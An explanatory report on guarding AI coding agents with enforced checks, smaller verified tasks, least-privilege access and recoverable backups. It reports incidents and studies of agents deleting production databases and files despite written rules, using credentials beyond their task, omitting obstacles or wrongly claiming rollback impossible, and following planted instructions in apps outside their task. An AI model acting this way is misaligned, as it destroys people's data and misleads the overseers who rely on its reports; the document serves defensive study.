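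Software can convert some written rules into enforced ones. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that reads a project's rules file and uses a language model to restate each rule so that it makes sense by itself. The restatement has to account for headings, since "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" should apply only to backend tests. A coding agent then writes a small program to check each rule. Some of these programs intercept commands before they run, while others search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of the project depend on which. Rules that need judgement go to a language model, which can warn but not block. An agent that breaks a rule gets a message identifying the rule and can try again.

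Sharma tested the tool with a GPT-5.2 agent on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects. With the rules only in the prompt, 67.0% of the agent's final patches had no detected violations. With the outside checks and up to five rounds of feedback, the share rose to 88.3%. When a second language model gave the feedback instead, the share was 50.3%. The agent also solved more tasks with the checks (57.3%) than without them (53.0%).

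The gap in compliance is less impressive than it looks, because Sharma measured compliance with the same checks that had given feedback to one agent but not to the agent with rules only in its prompt. The checks were also sometimes wrong. People who examined 384 violations flagged in existing code judged 82.8% of them correct. A patch can also follow every checked rule without fixing the fault, and 109 of the 265 compliant patches failed the benchmark's tests.

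Many rules are hard to enforce with built-in settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only 4.4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. "Do not run rails credentials" names a command that a deny setting can block. "Never commit secrets" has no match because no built-in control checks the contents of a commit for secrets. Other rules depend on circumstances that the software can't observe, such as whether a person has approved an action.

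Yan did not count enforcement by a team's own code, which could cover some of the remaining rules. The search method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those. Still, a developer reading such a file can't tell which rules have a control behind them, even from the wording, since rules containing "never" or "must" may or may not have one.

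Software can enforce part of the rule about the production database. A deny setting can block a named command, and a network limit can block connections to the server's address. "Ask before deleting production data" is harder to enforce because the software must distinguish production data from other data.

### What instructions can do

Instructions are still useful for anything a gate can't express, and they can change behaviour a great deal. In one of Dhuri's situations, OpenCode found a powerful token and, without the rules file, used it in all five runs. When the rules file included a rule against using credentials that OpenCode had not received for the task, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, although OpenCode tried to use it once and the gate blocked the attempt. Five runs are too few to be conclusive. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about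 an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

Agents can also follow written instructions too closely. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu in which about 90% of agents' choices followed a rules file that no longer matched the project's code. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A deployer who relies on written rules therefore has to keep them current.

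Some hidden failures involve no action that a gate could block. For example, a missing file may prevent an agent from running a test, and the agent may leave this out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests, these models left out such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI reported this result for its own models and harness, so the effect may differ elsewhere. But a deployer can try the same approach with little effort by telling the agent to list every obstacle and unfinished step in its final report.

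The case for written instructions may strengthen as models improve. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Instructions are also cheap. In Dhuri's experiment, the rules file added about 3 cents to a three-task Claude Code job that cost 78 cents.

Written guidance and enforced limits can work together. A refusal is easier to act on if the agent knows the reason and the permitted alternative, which is why the messages from Sharma's tool can include both. Refusals can also make a failure visible. When the simulated service refused a request in Dhuri's experiment, the agents stopped and reported the refusal in all 30 runs behind the gate, so a person reading those reports would have known the job was unfinished.

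### What gates miss and what they block

Once Meiklejohn's permit gate worked as designed, it still let through a change that made nearly every page of the app blank. The change had a valid permit and passed its tests, but the tests had examined the page only while it was loading, and the crash came when loading finished. Meiklejohn later added a test that fails when a page produces an uncaught error.

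The gate then hindered the repair. The crash happened during a live concert, when many people were using the app, and a rollback through the normal process would have taken ten minutes to pass the gate and the other automated checks. Meiklejohn couldn't wait that long and restored an earlier version directly through the hosting service. An earlier fault in the permit system had blocked every upload, including those meant to fix it.

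Gates can also block legitimate work when a rule is ambiguous. Sharma's tool is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, the rule "Use pnpm", which names a program for installing software packages, makes the tool block three rival programs throughout the project, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers can correct a wrong block, while a missed violation may go unnoticed. Strict interpretation is reasonable for unattended agents if someone reviews the blocks. Tasks also took longer with the checks, averaging 422 seconds compared with 328 without them.

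Limits are most worth enforcing where a breach would do lasting harm and the deployer can define the limit precisely, for example by naming a password, a server or a command. Preferences about style and requests for candid reports are better left as written instructions. For the refund job, the developer could withhold the production password and tell the agent in the rules file to work on the test database. The developer would also need an emergency method for restoring the shop, one that doesn't depend on the agent's gate and that the agent can't use.

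## Limiting the size of each task

A deployer can give an agent less work at a time and check each piece before the next one starts. This can limit failures that withholding the production password won't prevent, such as a refund button that doesn't issue refunds. In that case, the developer could first ask for only the call to the payment service, confirm in a test ledger that it moves money, and then ask for the button.

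### What a smaller task changes

A smaller task has fewer decisions that depend on earlier ones, so small failure rates compound less. Every piece of a divided job still has to succeed, so the gain comes from checking each piece, which lets the agent redo a failed one before anything depends on it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 linked bugs from 54 software projects, which shows how much a correct starting point helps. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

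A smaller task can also shorten the context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that the longest context any one window must handle matters more than the total amount of text in a job. It therefore proposes running each self-contained piece in its own window, so that the logs and dead ends of one piece don't carry over into the next.

Small tasks also help the person who checks the work. A developer can read a forty-line change closely and test it, which is hard with a change that touches thirty files. If the work is wrong, the developer throws away one piece instead of a day's output.

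### Rules in long sessions and crowded contexts

There is some evidence that agents follow rules less reliably as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all but the baseline sessions, a rules file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or modified with the comment "// @tracked". Agents never wrote this comment without the file, so wherever it appeared, the agent was following the rule. McMillan varied the file's length (from 25 to 500 lines), the rule's position, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on how often agents followed the rule.

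The agent complied less often as it wrote more code. The odds of including the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later.

The decline was not steady, though. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and agents then included the comment in 55% of the functions that followed. Compliance fell steeply when agents built an analytics dashboard and more gently when they reworked a sidebar, but showed no overall decline when they added a login system. McMillan found the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so the result is exploratory and needs replication.

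Those early omissions complicate the case for shorter sessions. A new session might reverse a gradual decline in compliance, but it may not help if the agent never properly adopts a rule in the first place. McMillan could not separate the two explanations and did not test whether dividing the work restores compliance. The study is a reason to try shorter sessions and to have software check any rule that matters.

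*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at crowded contexts. It studied 142 failed runs by agents using three 2025 models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) on airline, retail, file-management, customer-relations and medical-records tasks. One agent collected the right handling times for a set of customer-service cases but miscalculated their average. Given only the list of times, the model calculated the average correctly every time. The models also applied airline rules on changing a booking correctly in isolation but broke them during full runs, where the context also held standing instructions, the customer's messages and earlier tool output.

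Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, but the method is still useful because a deployer can rerun a failed step with only the information it needs. If the model now succeeds, a smaller task may help. If it fails again, the cause is something else. Song and colleagues moved some of the work out of the model instead of dividing the tasks. For example, they had the booking tool check the airline's rules itself. Together with other changes to the tools, this raised success rates by an average of 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of task.

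### How Anthropic divided a large build

In March 2026, Anthropic described a three-agent harness that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at the company, on the design.

The planner expands the request into a product specification that describes what to build but leaves out most technical detail, because a wrong detail at this stage would carry through into everything built on it. The generator then writes the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract" that defines when the feature is done.

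After the sprint, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the database and the interfaces between programs. It then grades the work against several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The single agent produced an application that looked right, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game with some flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. Each approach was tried only once, and the harness added a planner and an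 evaluator as well as smaller tasks, so the comparison can't show how much the smaller tasks contributed.

What happened when stronger models arrived is more informative:

| Part of the harness | Purpose | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Start a fresh agent with a written handover, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its window filled | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
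| Sprints | Keep each piece small enough for coherent work | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Turn a short request into a full specification | Kept, because the generator built too little without it |
| Evaluator | Test the running application | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

With Opus 4.6, the generator worked on a music-production program for over two hours without sprints. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later found that the record button captured no sound. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone.

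These are one engineer's judgements of individual builds, but they suggest that a deployer should retest its task sizes whenever it changes models. They don't show that long unchecked runs have become safe. On BOBA-Bench, the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 still left a third of its 20-request chains incomplete.

### How often to check

Frequent checks take time, but they reduce the work that must be redone after a failure. Engineers who run supercomputers face the same trade-off with silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Cosmic radiation, for example, can flip a bit in memory. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) derives the interval between checks that wastes the least time.

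Let W be the minutes of work between checks, V the cost of a check, C the cost of saving the state afterwards, and λ the number of hidden failures per minute of work. Checking and saving add (V + C)/W minutes to each minute of work. The chance that a stretch contains a failure is about λW, and a failure means redoing all W minutes, so the expected rework is λW × W per stretch, or λW per minute of work. The total overhead is:

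H(W) = (V + C)/W + λW

Longer stretches reduce the first term and increase the second. The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

−(V + C)/W² + λ = 0, so W* = √((V + C)/λ)

At this length the two terms are equal, and the overhead is 2√(λ(V + C)). If checking and saving together take five minutes and the agent has one hidden failure per 100 minutes, then W* = √(5/0.01) ≈ 22 minutes and the overhead is about 45%.

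The formula is approximate and works best when failures are rare, because it leaves out the chance that the repeated work fails too. Aupy and colleagues also give an exact version. The table below compares the two for this example, assuming that the check takes nearly all of the five minutes, as it would for code that takes a second to save.

| Minutes between checks | Overhead, simple formula | Overhead, exact |
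|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105% | 110% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% |
| 22 | 45% | 53% |
| 45 | 56% | 74% |
| 90 | 96% | 160% |

The exact optimum is 20 minutes, so the simple formula gives nearly the right interval, but it understates the overhead. The overhead changes little near the optimum and rises steeply at long intervals. A deployer who is unsure of the failure rate should therefore err towards checking too often.

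Silent errors call for more frequent checks than crashes do. A crash stops the work at once and wastes half a stretch on average, whereas a silent error wastes the whole stretch because nobody sees it until the check. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) traces the standard formula for crashes, √(2C/λ), to J. W. Young's work in 1974. With the same five minutes and the same failure rate, it gives 32 minutes between checks, compared with 22 for silent errors.

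If the harness saves the state without checking it, the saved copy may contain an error, and restoring it brings the error back. Keeping several copies helps only if someone can tell which is sound. The 2013 analysis finds that saving several times per check can be worthwhile when saving takes far less time than checking, as it usually does with code. After a failure, the harness then tests the copies in turn until it finds a good one.

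### Testing the formula on a language model

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of rule for language-model agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers, with each step using the previous answer, and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. With a check after every four steps and a return to the last good answer whenever a check failed, 99 of 100 did. Each checked chain used the equivalent of about 25 model calls, compared with 16 for an unchecked chain.

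A related test counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula correctly predicted that, of the intervals tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would use the fewest calls in total. When a check counted as 16 calls, it was best to check only once, at the end.

The formula assumes a perfect check, which the arithmetic task allows because a short program can compute the correct answer. It also assumes that a failure loses exactly one stretch of work, that failures arrive at a constant rate, and that each retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. Real work departs from all of these assumptions. An agent can often repair a fault without redoing the whole stretch, which favours longer stretches. But a failure that sends money to the wrong customers does far more harm than the time lost redoing the code, so a check should come before any such action, whatever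 the formula gives. Even in the arithmetic test, Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

The failure rate is also hard to know when failures are hidden, but a deployer can estimate it by auditing a sample of finished work. For coding, a rough starting point is the rate in BOBA-Bench, where about 4.5% of requests failed when everything earlier had passed. If a check costs a quarter as much as a request, the formula gives √(0.25/0.045) ≈ 2.4, or a check every two or three requests.

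An imperfect check can still help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues give the share of accepted pieces that are wrong as:

q = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − r))

Here ε is the share of attempts that are wrong, p is the chance that the check accepts a wrong attempt, and r is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If ε is 5%, p is 20% and r is 5%, about 1.1% of accepted pieces are wrong. The check then raises the chance that 20 pieces in a row are all correct from 36% to 80%, if errors are independent.

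### Where division fails

Splitting a job without checking the pieces leaves the errors in place. Agents on BOBA-Bench received small requests, one per conversation, and still completed only 51% of chains. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked maths problems. It got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when it received the whole chain in one call, and in 65 of 70 when it received one problem per call with the full history. It got all 70 chains right when each call contained only the earlier results it needed and a verifier accepted or rejected each answer. This last setup changed both the context and the checking, so the improvement may not come from the checks alone.

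Pieces that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. The refund button might send the amount in dollars to a function that expects cents, so someone has to test the assembled job as well. Huang (2026) makes the same point about permissions in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, arguing that a person can approve dozens of reasonable steps without ever approving the outcome they add up to. In one of Huang's examples, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted 1,206 records of business executives on the ninth day of a project. The agent also broke the user's written limits, so the case isn't purely one of harmless steps adding up.

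*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand a goal but divide it into steps that are incorrect, incomplete or badly ordered. Later steps depend on that order, and the agent has fewer ways to recover as the work proceeds. If the plan for the refund job leaves out partial refunds, every piece can pass its check and the shop still can't refund one item from an order of three. A person who reads the plan before work starts can catch such mistakes with little effort.

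When the pieces are very small, a model can fail repeatedly on a few hard steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. The models received the correct strategy and, in the most divided version, made each move in a separate call that showed only the current board. This generally worked better than solving the puzzle in one go. But the errors were concentrated on a few hard moves, which OpenAI's o4-mini got wrong more than half the time in the larger puzzles. Taking a majority vote over many attempts didn't help on those moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

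When given each move in isolation, o4-mini could not solve puzzles with more than 11 checkers a side. It solved puzzles with 13 a side, which take 195 moves, when it also had to predict several moves ahead at the points where its attempts disagreed. It worked without tools and is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current coding agents. They do show why retrying a failed piece of a task may not work. If an agent fails the same piece in the same way twice, the deployer could give it more of the surrounding job or try a different model, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves.

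### Delegating only what someone can verify

A stricter approach is to size each task according to the checks available. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls this "contract-first decomposition". A delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each piece matches an existing check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026) concludes from this that a plan should specify in advance how to show that each piece is complete.

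The rule would prevent the most basic form of false success, in which the agent's own report is the only evidence that it has finished. But the rule is a proposal with no experimental support, and a precise check can still test for the wrong thing.

Applied literally, it would also exclude much of what people now ask agents to do. Tomašev and colleagues themselves give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and designing a compelling logo as an example of work that depends on taste. Dividing such work further doesn't obviously help. A test can confirm a logo's dimensions and colours, but not that people will like it. Huang argues that an instruction without a formally specified outcome is closer to a licence than to a task, and that most open-ended use of agents would involve instructions of this kind.

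Tomašev and colleagues expect subjective tasks to need a person who states what they want and gives feedback over several rounds, and they would assign some pieces of work to humans outright. They also accept that for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, arranging all this can take more effort than the work is worth.

A deployer could use the rule more modestly, to decide which jobs an agent may do unattended. "Add a button that refunds what the customer paid" qualifies because a test can press the button and check the refund in the ledger. A developer who asks an agent to "make the order page friendlier" should plan to look at the page before customers do, because a test can't check friendliness in the same way.

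## Limiting access and making actions reversible

Checking each piece of a job limits how far an error spreads, but a single command can do lasting damage before the first check. A deployer can guard against this by restricting what the agent can access and making sure people can undo its actions.

Restricting an agent's access applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. Many agents start with far more access than their tasks require. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's account. Unless someone sets limits, it can delete any file the developer can delete and use any password saved on the disk.

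### One tool call and the limits around it

Suppose the refund job needs a new column in the orders table to record how much money each customer has received back. The agent writes a short script to add the column and requests a command to run it.

The harness starts the command in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the operating system limits which files, programs and network addresses the command can use. The command runs under a separate account that the developer created for the agent. This account can change a copy of the shop's code. It can read the software libraries but not alter them, and it can't see the developer's home folder, which contains saved passwords.

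The script then connects to the database. A network limit allows connections only to the test database and a site that supplies software packages, so this connection goes through. To log in, the script uses a credential that works only on the test database and expires after an hour. The database server allows the agent's account to add columns and rows but not to delete tables. The orders in the test database are invented, so even a badly wrong script harms no customers.

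If the script takes its address from an old settings file and tries to reach the production database instead, the connection fails. If the developer had mistakenly put the production address on the network list, the login would still fail. In both cases the agent receives an error, so the failure is less likely to go unnoticed.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Use of the developer's own files and saved passwords | Damage to files that the agent's account may change |
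| Read-only files | Changes to libraries and original data | Misreading or copying their contents |
| Sandbox | Access to the rest of the computer | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Network limit | Connections to production and to unknown addresses | Harmful requests to an allowed address |
| Short-lived credential | Use of a forgotten credential weeks later | Misuse before it expires |
| Separate test system | Damage to real orders | Faults that appear only after release |

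A sandbox can limit the damage from commands that nobody would think to forbid. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later ran a command to delete it. On the command line, "~" stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. A person could easily have approved the command. In a sandbox without the developer's home directory, it would have destroyed little of value. Sandboxes can have flaws, however, and agents have occasionally got out of test environments.

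Docker also describes a man who used Anthropic's Cowork agent to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos. The limit was only an instruction, and the agent had much wider access to the disk.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's system. Crane describes what happened in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

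The agent came across a credential that did not match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. A single request removed the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

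Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own action isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with the events.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

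*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reported that Railway restored the data from its backups on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive connected with Crane. Railway stored its disaster backups at another site, but the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on Crane's screen.

Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything in the account. But in Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that customers could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. Crane's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

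A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Workspace and project tokens restrict where a request can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe them as restricting which operations it can perform. A token for managing the production site's domains could perhaps still have been used to delete the production volume. Keeping the token away from the agent would have been more reliable, for example by running the agent in a sandbox that held only the files for its task. If the task didn't require requests to Railway, blocking them at the network level would also have stopped the deletion.

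Other controls would have limited the damage. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but requests sent by software deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. If Crane had kept a recent backup under a separate account, he could have restored the data himself on Friday.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that issues short-lived tokens, stores no tokens on disk and asks the customer which projects to include. The service offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent using it cannot go rogue is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

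### The 48,000 deleted files

Evidence for the September 2026 deletion is weaker. It comes from a developer's Reddit post, since removed, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other news reports summarised. The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working files alone.

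Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folder entries that point to another folder, and these pointed to the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, including 48,218 working files and only about 7,300 that it was meant to delete. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar.

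The project used Git, a version-control system that stores earlier versions of a project's files so that people can restore them. The agent had also deleted much of this stored history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

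The agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but this honest report did not restore the files.

Read-only access to the original files would have prevented the loss, because any attempt to delete them through a junction would have failed. A mirror made of real copies would also have prevented it. Before starting, the developer could have tested whether the mirror was separate by deleting a dummy file from it and checking whether the file also vanished from the working folder. A copy of the Git repository on another server would have limited the loss to work done since the last upload, as long as the agent's credentials couldn't delete or rewrite that copy.

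### Changes in apps that the task did not require

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how often agents act outside their assigned job, which individual incidents can't show. They used AppWorld, the same simulated apps that Advani used, and gave 16 models 618 tasks, first in their ordinary form and then with hazards added. One hazard was a passage, in text the agent was likely to read, that asked for a change in an app the user's task did not involve. The agents could reach every app, and nothing blocked the change. Trying to change something in an app outside the task counted as a violation, but reading the app or logging in to it did not.

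Agents tried to change an unauthorised app in 24.5% of the runs with such a passage, compared with 0.5% of the runs without any hazard, so they seldom did this unless something they read suggested it. They caused an irreversible effect outside the task's scope in 25.2% of the runs with the passage. The average share of tasks completed correctly fell from 69.5% to 53.6%.

Stronger models generally lost more. Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 96.6% to 53.2% and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 65.2%, while one of the weakest models, Qwen3.5 35B, dropped only from 39.8% to 38.9%. This may be partly because stronger agents found more of the planted text.

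These percentages don't estimate what would happen in an ordinary inbox, because Lia and Dipta wrote the hazards and chose where to put them. Placement can matter a lot. A different hazard, an instruction hidden in a record by someone with no role in the task, reduced the models' successes by 3.6% when it appeared in an email and by 24.3% in a text message.

Lia and Dipta did not test access limits, but if the harness gives the agent credentials only for the apps the task requires, attempts to change other apps fail. On another benchmark, FORGE-BENCH, violations occurred only when an unsafe action was available.

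### How developers limit agents in practice

Choosing the right access is harder in a real product, where the agent handles many kinds of request. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for customers and office workers. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls they used for each.

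Nine developers said they controlled which data and tools the agent could use. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as the person using it, so that nobody could use the agent to see records they weren't allowed to open. One team restricted which tools the agent could combine. For example, the agent could not use Google Search together with a sales database that held confidential data if Google Search wasn't approved to receive that data. Each tool might be harmless alone, but using both could send private data outside the company.

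Eight developers restricted the agent's environment, for example by giving it tools with a narrow, clearly defined purpose. Seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, such as running a function that deletes a policy. Another 15 made behaviour more predictable by replacing some of the agent's choices with fixed steps, actions or output formats. One of the 15 turned its agent into a predefined workflow.

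Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Of the 35 developers, 22 were concerned about the additional engineering work, partly because someone has to maintain the controls after release. Nine had postponed protective measures because of time pressure.

The numbers count the developers who raised each subject and do not measure how common or effective each control is. All the developers worked at one company and had already tried to reduce agent risks, so developers elsewhere may use fewer controls. Several doubted their own safeguards. One, whose agent received its access rules as instructions, said these rules were not real constraints because the agent could break them.

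### Making actions reversible

A deployer can't predict every mistake, so it also helps to make mistakes easy to undo. The simplest method is to delay the effect of an action. Railway, for example, lets customers collect changes to a project and review the differences before they take effect. Developers similarly keep an agent's changes in a pull request until someone else merges them.

Version control keeps earlier versions, so a change can be undone after it has taken effect. It works well for code and other text but doesn't usually cover the contents of a live database, so the shop needs backups for those. As the two deletions show, stored versions and backups need to be beyond the agent's reach. A backup account that can add new copies but not delete old ones gives good protection even if the agent obtains its password.

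Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab argues that accidental deletions are a problem with the tools, not with people's skill, and describes Railway's 48-hour grace period as a remedy. Crane noticed the loss at PocketOS quickly, so two days would have been ample, but that could be too short for a less visible deletion. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, and a company that closes for the weekend may not notice until Monday.

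Agents can also be wrong about whether an action is reversible. After the Replit agent in Huang's example deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, it told him a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025). Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. Before giving an agent access, a deployer should therefore test the recovery procedure by deleting something unimportant and restoring it.

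Some actions cannot be undone. Once a refund reaches a customer's bank account, a shop can only ask for the money back. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, and a published password remains exposed even after someone deletes the page, although the shop can replace the password. The shop can hold such actions in a queue, so that someone can cancel them before they take effect, or limit their size. If the payment service allows at most $500 of automated refunds a day and someone checks the ledger every three days, an error can cost about $1,500 before anyone finds it.

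Payments create a further problem when a request fails without a clear result. Lia and Dipta tested this by returning an error that did not show whether a change had taken effect. Agents mishandled the error in up to 49.7% of runs, usually by repeating the request without checking. In 41.3% of the mishandled runs, the action took effect twice, which for a refund would mean paying the customer twice. A payment service can prevent this by requiring a unique key with each request, the precaution that Codex CLI added in Dhuri's experiment.

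### Finding a fault before the last good copy expires

Most organisations delete old backups to save space. A hidden failure can therefore become permanent even if every backup worked as planned.

Suppose the shop backs up its database every morning and keeps each copy for 30 days. On day 0, a few hours after the morning backup, an agent runs a script that rounds every stored order total down to a whole dollar. The script reports no error. On day 45, an accountant finds that the totals don't match the bank records.

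The last good copy was from the morning of day 0, and the shop deleted it on day 30, so the accountant is 15 days too late to recover it. Every remaining copy dates from day 15 or later and contains the rounded totals. Levy and Berger (2026) warn in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* that failures may go undetected until "the recoverability window has closed".

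The length of the window depends on how often the shop makes copies as well as how long it keeps them. If it makes a copy every b days and keeps each for R days, the last good copy may already be almost b days old when the fault occurs. The shop can count on a recovery window of only:

R − b days

For daily copies kept for 30 days, this gives 29 days. Longer gaps between copies make more difference, as the schedules in Railway's *Backups* show.

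| Schedule | Days each copy lasts | Guaranteed recovery window | Good copy left on day 45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 | 5 days | No |
| Weekly | 27 | 20 days | No |
| Monthly | 89 | 59 days | Yes, from up to 30 days before the fault |

With the monthly schedule, the shop can still find the original totals on day 45. But if it restored the whole database from the monthly copy, it would lose between 45 and 75 days of legitimate orders. It would do better to load the copy separately, look up the original totals and correct only the affected rows. Orders placed in the last few weeks before the fault may be missing from the copy, so the shop would have to reconstruct their totals from payment records. It would also have to correct any reports or refunds based on the wrong totals.

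Finding faults sooner can be as useful as keeping copies longer. Suppose faults take 20 days to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. The share still undiscovered after 30 days is then:

e^(−30/20) ≈ 0.22

About 22% of faults would be found only after a 30-day backup had been deleted. Keeping the copies for 90 days would reduce this to about 1%. Keeping them for 30 days but finding faults in 10 days on average would reduce it to 5%, and would also leave less damaged work to repair. Real faults don't follow this pattern so neatly, since the ones that people miss in the first week are often the hardest to see. Keeping a few copies for much longer costs little and helps protect against those faults.

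### Permitted mistakes and broad exceptions

Access limits can't stop an agent from misusing access that it needs. An agent that is allowed to edit refund code can still write code that refunds the wrong amount. In Lia and Dipta's experiment, the most damaging hazard was a message from someone who had no authority to change the user's request. Agents followed such messages in 43.1% of runs, and the models failed an average of 42.2% of the tasks they had previously completed. In one example, a user asks the agent to set a particular password for a payment app, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. Blocking the agent from changing the password would also have prevented it from doing what the user asked.

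It's also hard to know in advance what access a job requires. The refund button might depend on a shipping module that the developer left out of the sandbox, or on a software package from a site that the network limit blocks. Each omission stops the work until someone responds. After several interruptions, a developer may give the agent access to the whole network or a token that works everywhere, and then forget to revoke that access.

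This can easily happen even without an interruption. PocketOS's token had far more access than the work required because the easiest way to create a token granted that much. It is safer to grant a narrow exception that covers one operation on one system and expires when the task ends. A deployer can also run a few trial jobs in the sandbox, log what the agent requests and base the permissions on that log, though a trial won't reveal every legitimate need.

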